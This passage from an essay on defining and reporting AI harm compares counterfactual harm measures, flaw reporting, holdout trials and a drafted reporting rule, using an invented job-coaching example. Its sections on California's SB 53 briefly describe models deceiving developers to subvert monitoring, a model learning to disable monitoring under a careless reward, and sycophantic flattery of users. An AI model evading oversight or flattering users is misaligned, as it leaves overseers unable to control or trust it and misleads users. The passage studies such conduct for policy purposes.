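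Unlike trend reporting for medical devices, this method can measure harm that has been present since a system's launch. The estimate of 2.4 million conversations with undesired answers in 2024 would hold even if the chatbots had been no better in 2023. But the method's labels do depend on change. In the version that allows for uncertainty, a result is unclassifiable if either exposure or the risk per exposure stays flat, so a chatbot that gave the same bad answers to the same number of people every year would have no label, however many people it harmed.

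Mengesha and colleagues acknowledge that the method also misses a spike that reverses within a period, so comparing whole years would miss the few days in 2025 when OpenAI's sycophantic GPT-4o update was live.

### When there is nothing to count

The chatbot study can count harmful events because a reader can judge from a conversation whether the answer was bad. The coaching service has no equivalent check. Of the jobseekers with poor prospects whom the service ranks, 3,750 remain out of work per year, but the records don't show which 200 of them are the statistical victims.

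Changes in that count could also mislead. Suppose the economy improves and only 3,500 of these 5,000 jobseekers remain out of work the following year. The apparent risk per person falls from 75% to 70%, but the ranking may waste as much coaching as before. A recession would make the ranking look more harmful even if coaching had stopped making any difference and the choice of whom to coach therefore no longer affected how many people found work.

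The analyst could instead define the harmful event as a job that the service failed to add. She would then need a trial to estimate the gains from coaching, and would have to decide which policy to credit with adding those jobs. Mengesha and colleagues say that a full analysis should consider net harm, subtracting any harm that AI prevents by replacing something worse. For the coaching service, the result again depends on which policy the service is compared with.

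They also recommend surveys and data from providers when a harm is too diffuse or private for individual reports. Surveys could measure how many jobseekers are unemployed, or how many chatbot users feel dependent. But a survey of the service's jobseekers could not identify the lost jobs any better than the service's records can.

### Reporting flaws before anyone is harmed

Researchers can report a defect in a system without counting harm. Wei and Heim (2025), in *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, distinguish AI issues or flaws, which are conditions of a system, from incidents, which are events. A hazardous condition becomes a prerequisite for an incident once the system is exposed to the outside world, and a near miss or actual harm may follow. On this account, the coaching system had a flaw from the day its designers chose the wrong target, before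 the service ranked anyone.

Longpre and colleagues proposed in 2025 that outside researchers should have a standard way to report flaws in general-purpose AI, with legal protection for people who look for them in good faith. Their proposal borrows from software security, where companies invite researchers to report weaknesses that no attacker has yet used. They also want a way to pass reports on to other companies that the same flaw may affect. Like the issue tier in the AI Incident Database, their system would let people report a problem without evidence that it has caused harm.

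A short flaw report on the coaching system could explain that the system predicts who will find work with coaching, although the service needs to know whose chances coaching improves. Its author would only need to know what the system predicts and have a reason to think that this differs from what the service needs to know. She would not need to show a rise in unemployment or count the missing jobs.

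The service could reply that the system works as documented, so the author would have to appeal to the wider purpose of getting people into work. Her report also would not show how much the flaw mattered. It would read the same whether the ranking lost 150 jobs or two, so a regulator with hundreds of such reports would still need trials to decide which to pursue.

It is also unclear who would write the report. Wei and Heim recommend collecting information from many kinds of people when harm is spread out. They cite American pesticide reporting, which involves farm workers, poison control centres, doctors and laboratories. At an employment service, an economist with access to the data would be better placed to report than the caseworkers. Caseworkers are the obvious people to ask, but evidence from job-training programmes suggests they are poor at predicting who will gain from help.

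Penalties could discourage people inside the service from reporting. Wei and Heim observe that reporting systems seldom both help an industry learn and hold companies responsible, because people who fear a fine are less willing to volunteer information. A confidential channel intended for learning may therefore reveal more proxies that were badly chosen.

### A California rule that does not require harm

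A law can drop the requirement for realised harm and still require a departure from normal behaviour. California's SB 53 applies to developers of the most advanced AI models, known as frontier models, and obliges them to report "critical safety incidents". Sidhu and colleagues set out its four categories:

- unauthorised access to a model's weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour), or their modification or theft, that results in death or injury;
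- harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialised;
- loss of control of a model that causes death or injury;
- a model's use of deceptive techniques against its developer to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring.

California's definition of a critical safety incident covers deception by a model even if nobody is hurt, provided the behaviour occurs outside a test designed to elicit it and shows a materially increased catastrophic risk. A developer has 15 days to report a critical safety incident to the state's Office of Emergency Services. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, it must inform an appropriate authority within 24 hours. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in 2027, uses the same definition. An earlier version of the act would have tied safety incidents to thresholds of 100 deaths or serious injuries, or a billion dollars in damage.

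The clause on deception lets regulators learn of a danger before it causes harm, but it applies only if an investigator finds that a model subverted its developer's controls. The clause would not cover the coaching system even if the law applied to ordinary software, because the system follows its instructions and conceals nothing.

A badly chosen objective can still lead to a reportable case. If a developer rewarded a model for completing tasks without checking how it did so, the model might learn to disable monitoring that slowed it down. The deception clause could then apply, provided that the catastrophic risk was high enough. But the clause would not require a report if a similar mistake in the reward taught a model to flatter millions of users in full view of its developer.

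## Defining harm against a stated comparison policy

Trend reporting compares a medical device's incident rate with the rate in its manufacturer's own documents, and the other reporting duties do not specify a comparison. A definition of harm could specify one. On the most widely accepted philosophical account, an action harms a person if she would have been better off without it. Since 2022 computer scientists have expressed this idea in formulas, which require the user to supply a default to compare against.

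### Harm compared with a default action

Richens, Beard and Thompson (2022), in *Counterfactual harm*, begin with a disease that kills half of untreated patients. Treatment 1 cures 60% of patients and does nothing for the other 40%, half of whom die. Treatment 2 cures 80% and kills 20%. Both treatments leave 80% of patients alive, but some of the people whom treatment 2 kills would have recovered on their own. To capture this difference, Richens and colleagues compare what happened to a patient with what would have happened under a default action. When there is a limited number of possible outcomes, their measure of harm is

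h(a, x, y) = Σ P(Y(ā) = y* | a, x, y) × max{0, U(ā, x, y*) − U(a, x, y)}.

- a is the action someone took, and ā is the default action.
- x is the background that the action cannot change, such as a patient's medical history.
- y is what actually happened, and y* is something that could have happened under the default. The sum runs over every possible y*.
- Y(ā) is the outcome under the default, and P is its probability given everything known about the case. This probability comes from a causal model, a set of equations for how actions lead to outcomes.
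- U is the person's utility, a number for how good the result is for her.

The "max" term keeps only the possibilities where the default would have been better. Reversing the subtraction gives the benefit, b. With no treatment as the default, treatment 1 harms nobody and treatment 2 harms 10% of patients, because half of the 20% it kills would have survived the disease.

Richens and colleagues prove that expected benefit minus expected harm equals the difference in average utility between the action and the default. Someone who cares only about average utility will therefore accept any amount of harm in exchange for an equal amount of benefit. A more cautious decision-maker can give harm extra weight. In a model of the drug aripiprazole, based on trial data, a dose slightly below the most effective one reduced expected harm by 90% and the treatment's effect by only 2%.

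For the coaching service, let U be 1 for a person in work and 0 for anyone else. Suppose a jobseeker with poor prospects got no place and stayed unemployed. If the default is to coach her, h is the probability that coaching would have got her a job, which is at least 27%. If the default is to coach no one, she got what the default would have given her, so h is zero. Richens and colleagues leave the choice of default to whoever applies the formula, and argue that the context usually suggests one. For example, the default for a doctor who neglects a required treatment should be to follow the clinical guidelines, and the default for a passing stranger with no duty of care should be to do nothing.

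### Harm compared with a default utility

Beckers, Chockler and Halpern (2022), in *A Causal Analysis of Harm*, replace the default action with a default utility, d, which is roughly how well off a person could expect to be. An action harms someone if it meets two conditions:

- H1: the actual outcome o is worse than the default, so u(o) < d, where u is the person's utility.
- H2: there was an alternative action, and taking the actual one instead of it caused o instead of a better outcome o′, so u(o) < u(o′).

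H1 separates harm from a failure to help. If Batman considers giving Robin a set of golf clubs and then keeps them, Robin would have been better off with the clubs, but Batman hasn't harmed him because Robin had no reason to expect them. A diner who leaves no tip harms an American waiter, who relies on tips, but perhaps not a waiter in a European country where people don't expect them. An unemployed jobseeker is not harmed if she could expect only the job market's usual result, but she may be harmed if she was entitled to help that works.

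H2 requires an investigator to name the alternative policy. If that policy is "rank people by how much they gain from coaching", it doesn't matter that staff might have picked the same people as the software. Naming the policy avoids a problem in the AI Incident Database's but-for test.

A third condition, H3, defines "strict harm" and requires that the alternative would not have turned out worse than what happened. Beckers and colleagues illustrate it with a self-driving car that injures its driver by hitting a safety fence to avoid a stationary car. The manufacturer and the driver disagree about which alternatives belong in the comparison. The manufacturer considers only hitting the fence or doing nothing, and doing nothing would have injured the driver more. The driver adds a third option, which is to alert him so that he can steer around the obstacle. If he is right that he could have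 done so, the car strictly harmed him.

They describe a similar dispute over a hospital's diagnostic software, which is more accurate than human doctors overall but misses one patient's operable brain tumour. The family compares the result with a human diagnosis. The hospital might reply that using the software is the best policy, and that only outcomes possible under that policy count. The European Commission's draft but-for test leads to the hospital's conclusion whenever a system works as specified.

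*Quantifying Harm* (Beckers, Chockler and Halpern, 2022) turns the conditions into an amount:

harm = max{0, min[d, u(o′)] − u(o)}.

If there are several alternatives, the harm is the largest amount that any of them gives. The "min" term prevents an investigator from blaming someone for failing to do the impossible. If custom requires a $20 tip but a diner has only $5 in cash, leaving $1 harms the waiter by $4. Even with this limit on each person's harm, the total can be more than the service could have prevented, because it could have coached any one of the 9,000 people it left out but not all of them. An investigator therefore has to compare whole allocations of the 1,000 places.

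Beckers and colleagues object to using no treatment as the default, because a doctor who treats nobody would then harm nobody. They instead take being cured as the default for the two treatments, compare all the options at once, and find that treatment 1 harms 16% of patients and treatment 2 harms 20%. Richens and colleagues reply that this approach attributes harm to harmless actions and that the calculation is impractical for complex systems.

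Both also discuss a doctor who follows standard guidelines and gives a drug that causes a rare allergic reaction. If following the guidelines is the default action, the measured harm is zero. Richens and colleagues would choose no treatment as the default. The same problem would arise if a reporting law used standard industry practice as its comparison. Predicting cost was standard practice when hospitals used Impact Pro, so its cost label would have counted as harmless under such a law.

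### The coaching system against three policies

The coaching system's 50 added jobs are a gain or a loss depending on the comparison policy. A lottery that gave 500 places to each half of the list would add 125 jobs, and the better ranking would add 200.

| Comparison policy | Effect of the system on the group | People worse off under the system | People better off under the system |
|---|---|---|---|
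| No coaching | 50 jobs gained | 0 to 200 | 50 to 250 |
| A lottery for the places | 75 jobs lost | 120 to 505 | 45 to 430 |
| Places for people with poor prospects | 150 jobs lost | 200 to 650 | 50 to 500 |

The software, the predictions and the jobseekers are the same in every row, so a definition has to specify which row counts.

The figures for the group are exact, but those for individuals are ranges. A trial can show that 25% of people with poor prospects find work without coaching and 45% with it. Coaching may have helped 20% and hurt nobody, or it may have helped 45% and kept another 25% from getting a job they would otherwise have found, for instance because they were in a classroom while an employer was hiring. Either would produce the same trial results. If coaching never prevents anyone from finding a job, the lowest number in each range is correct, but the trial cannot confirm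 this.

*What's the Harm?* (2022) points out that a change with no average effect can still leave many people worse off, and calculates the narrowest possible limits on their number. Background information about people can narrow such limits. An investigator might want them for a case like the first row of the table, where the system looks harmless compared with no coaching, but coaching may have kept up to 200 of the people the system selected from getting a job.

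### Whether a definition should count individuals

Some decision-makers have good reason to give individual harm extra weight. *An Axiomatic Foundation for Decisions with Counterfactual Utility* (Koch, Imai and Strzalecki, 2026) describes a hypothetical judge choosing between releasing people before trial and imposing cash bail. With bail, 86% are not rearrested, compared with 83% with release. If each person's two possible outcomes are independent, bail prevents a rearrest for 14% of people and causes one for 12%. A judge who considers it worse to cause harm than to fail to prevent it could reasonably choose release.

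*Perspectives on harm in personalized medicine* (2023) warns that when the outcome is death, a rule based on individual harm will in general lead to more deaths than one based on group results. The follow-up, *Rejoinder to "Perspectives on 'harm' in personalized medicine"* (2024), argues that the two approaches always agree on whether a treatment is harmful if they use the same data and minimal assumptions. On that view, an authority doesn't need the individual approach to detect harm.

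Counting individuals can also produce contradictory rankings. Sawant and Stensrud (2025), in *Counterfactual Harm*, invent three options for patients with latent tuberculosis, an infection that has not become active:

| Option | Results |
|---|---|
| No treatment | 1/6 die, 5/6 still have latent tuberculosis |
| Strong antibiotics | 1/2 recover with side effects, 1/2 develop extensively drug-resistant tuberculosis |
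| Weak antibiotics | 1/6 recover without side effects, 5/6 develop multiple drug-resistant tuberculosis |

Sawant and Stensrud rank latent tuberculosis above both resistant forms, and the extensively resistant form just above death. By this ranking, at least half of patients do better with strong antibiotics than with no treatment, and at least half do better with weak antibiotics than with strong ones. But at least two thirds do better with no treatment than with weak antibiotics. If a law compared each update of a medical system only with the previous version, by counting how many patients were better or worse off, a company could pass at every step and still end up with a worse system than it started with.

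Sawant and Stensrud prefer to compare average utility across the group, which cannot produce a circular ranking of treatments if everyone uses the same utility scale. The ranking still depends on the utilities chosen. One set puts strong antibiotics first and no treatment last, and another reverses the order.

Koch and colleagues defend the individual approach by proving that it is consistent if decision-makers rank complete descriptions of what would happen to each person under every option. Contradictions can appear when the standard of judgement changes with the options available. A regulator can avoid them by using the same comparison policy for every version of a system. In the coaching example, where a person is either in work or not, the circle can arise only if the regulator gives individual losses extra weight.

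Harm is still difficult to measure. According to Koch and colleagues, most measures that depend on individual harm require knowing how each person would fare under several options at once, which no data show. The exceptions are "additive" measures, which add up a separate score for each option and so need only group results. *Statistical Decision Theory with Counterfactual Loss* (2025) shows that with only two options, any additive measure ranks policies the same way as some ordinary measure based on what actually happened.

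A reporting rule that compares a system with one other policy should therefore use the group total, which a trial can measure. It could also require separate totals for groups named in advance, because an overall gain can hide a loss for one of them. Beckers and colleagues similarly propose adding up the harm to individuals and imposing a penalty if the average harm in a listed group exceeds the general average by a set amount.

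### Holdouts, declared outcomes and alternative targets

To measure a group total, someone has to run the comparison policy or find records that can stand in for it. The most direct way is a randomised holdout, which withholds a system, or a change to it, from a random group of people while everyone else gets it. The Knight-Georgetown Institute's *Better Feeds* (2025), a set of expert guidelines on recommender systems, proposes making holdouts compulsory for online platforms. Platforms would exempt some users from design changes for at least 12 months, publish the combined results and submit to independent audits.

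This kind of holdout compares a new design with the old one, so it can't reveal a bad objective that both designs share. Comparing a ChatGPT update with the previous version has the same limitation. To reveal a shared bad objective, the holdout group would need a feed ranked by a different objective.

The coaching service could run such a test without adding places. It could take 200 places at random from the 1,000 people the system selected, give them to 200 people drawn at random from the half with poor prospects, and then compare coached and uncoached people within each group. On the invented figures, the test would have about an 86% chance of detecting that the gains differ. The best estimate would be 150 lost jobs for every 1,000 places, with a 95% confidence interval from about 54 to 246. The test would add 30 jobs, because it moves places to people who gain more. If people with good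 prospects gained more by the same margin, it would instead result in 30 fewer jobs.

A holdout is useful only if someone measures the right result, so a rule could also require a declared outcome, separate from the quantity the system optimises. The Knight-Georgetown Institute wants platforms to publish the weights in their ranking formulas, how they measure "long-term user value", and the internal metrics they use to assess their product teams. Its *Better Feeds EU Policy Brief 2025* defines long-term user value as results that match users' considered, forward-looking aspirations or preferences. Clicks cannot measure this, so platforms would need other data, such as the user surveys the institute gives as an example. The coaching service could declare "jobs added per 1,000 places" as its outcome even if its software still predicted placement rates.

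A regulator could instead require developers to train a second version of a system on an alternative target and compare the two versions' choices. Researchers exposed the cost label in the hospital algorithm this way. The coaching service's existing records don't allow such a test, but once the service had run a trial, it could use the results to test other rankings too.

| Method | Who has the data | Main cost | Main weakness |
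|---|---|---|---|
| Randomised holdout | The organisation that runs the system | Time, and a different service for some people | May test only the latest change |
| Declared outcome | The same organisation, or a survey firm | Following people up for months | Provides no comparison on its own |
| Alternative target | Whoever holds the training data and outcome records | Retraining, and safe access for outsiders | Often cannot show who benefits from help |

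The company that builds a system may have none of these outcome data. For example, an employment service knows who found work, but its software supplier may know only what the system predicted. The EU AI Act requires the provider to report, so a comparison rule would also have to require the organisation using the system to share its results or run the test.

Platforms have the data and the software, but little reason to publish an unfavourable comparison. In their paper on the browser-extension experiment, *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization* (2024), Piccardi and colleagues explain that fear of lawsuits and dependence on revenue from engagement limit what platforms are willing to test.

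### What a reporting rule could say

The Knight-Georgetown proposals concern recommender systems and are not a definition of an AI incident. The following wording is invented to show how a definition could use the same methods:

> Before using an AI system to allocate a limited service, an organisation must publish the outcome the service is meant to improve and the policies it will compare the system with. One of these policies must be a lottery for the same places. The organisation must report an incident if the outcome for the people concerned, taken together, is worse than under any of these policies by more than a published margin.

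Under this rule, the coaching loss could count as an incident even without a malfunction, a date or a named victim. With a margin of 50 jobs, the estimated loss of 75 against the lottery would be large enough to report. However, the test with 200 places would give a confidence interval from about 27 to 123. The rule would have to specify whether the best estimate is enough or whether the whole interval must lie above the margin. The stricter standard would require a larger or longer test.

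### Objections

Every system does worse than some conceivable alternative. If coaching never prevents anyone from getting a job, an official who knew whom it would help could add 1,000 jobs with the same 1,000 places. Even the better ranking adds 800 fewer jobs than this impossible policy. A workable rule therefore has to name policies for comparison that the organisation could have used with the information it had. It can also allow some harm. *Controlling Counterfactual Harm in Decision Support Systems Based on Prediction Sets* (2024) does both for software that helps experts classify things. It compares the expert's accuracy with and without the software, and looks for settings that keep the average harm below a limit chosen by the user.

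A lottery is a good minimum standard because it needs no predictions, and an organisation that does worse than chance should explain why. But it is a low standard, since a ranking that added 130 jobs would beat the lottery and still add 70 fewer than the better policy. A lottery also makes no sense in an emergency ward, where the obvious alternative is to treat the sickest patients first.

Authorities might receive more reports than they could read, which the European Commission's draft guidance tries to prevent. Some reports would result from chance alone. If 1,000 services had systems exactly as good as a lottery and each ran a test at the usual 5% level, about 50 would appear to do worse. A margin would filter out most of these. Annual reports would also suit this evidence better than a 15-day deadline, since one report can cover a system's effect on thousands of people.

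Providers would have an incentive to choose easy comparisons, since almost any coaching programme looks good next to none. Beckers and colleagues regard disagreement about the default as a useful feature of their definition, because it shows what people are really arguing about. In a reporting law, however, the freedom to choose the default would let a company decide whether it had caused an incident. The regulator should therefore set at least one comparison, and companies should have to publish any others before they see the results.

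Withholding a service to run a test can be unethical, particularly if people already know that it works and there is enough for everyone. This objection is weaker when places are scarce. The coaching service would turn away 9,000 people even without a test, so the holdout changes only who they are. Beckers and colleagues note that people are more troubled by a policy that puts all the risk on one person than by one that gives everyone the same small risk. Where even a temporary loss could be dangerous, as with some hospital patients, it is safer to test an alternative target on past records.

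Finally, audits may suit the task better than incident reports. An incident report normally starts with something a person noticed, whereas a comparison requires planning, a control group and months of data. This objection is largely right, and an employment service should not wait for a complaint before checking its ranking. But audit findings don't automatically enter the records that researchers and regulators use to count AI harm. If an audit found 150 missing jobs and the incident definition still required a malfunction, the statistics would omit the loss even though the auditor knew about it.
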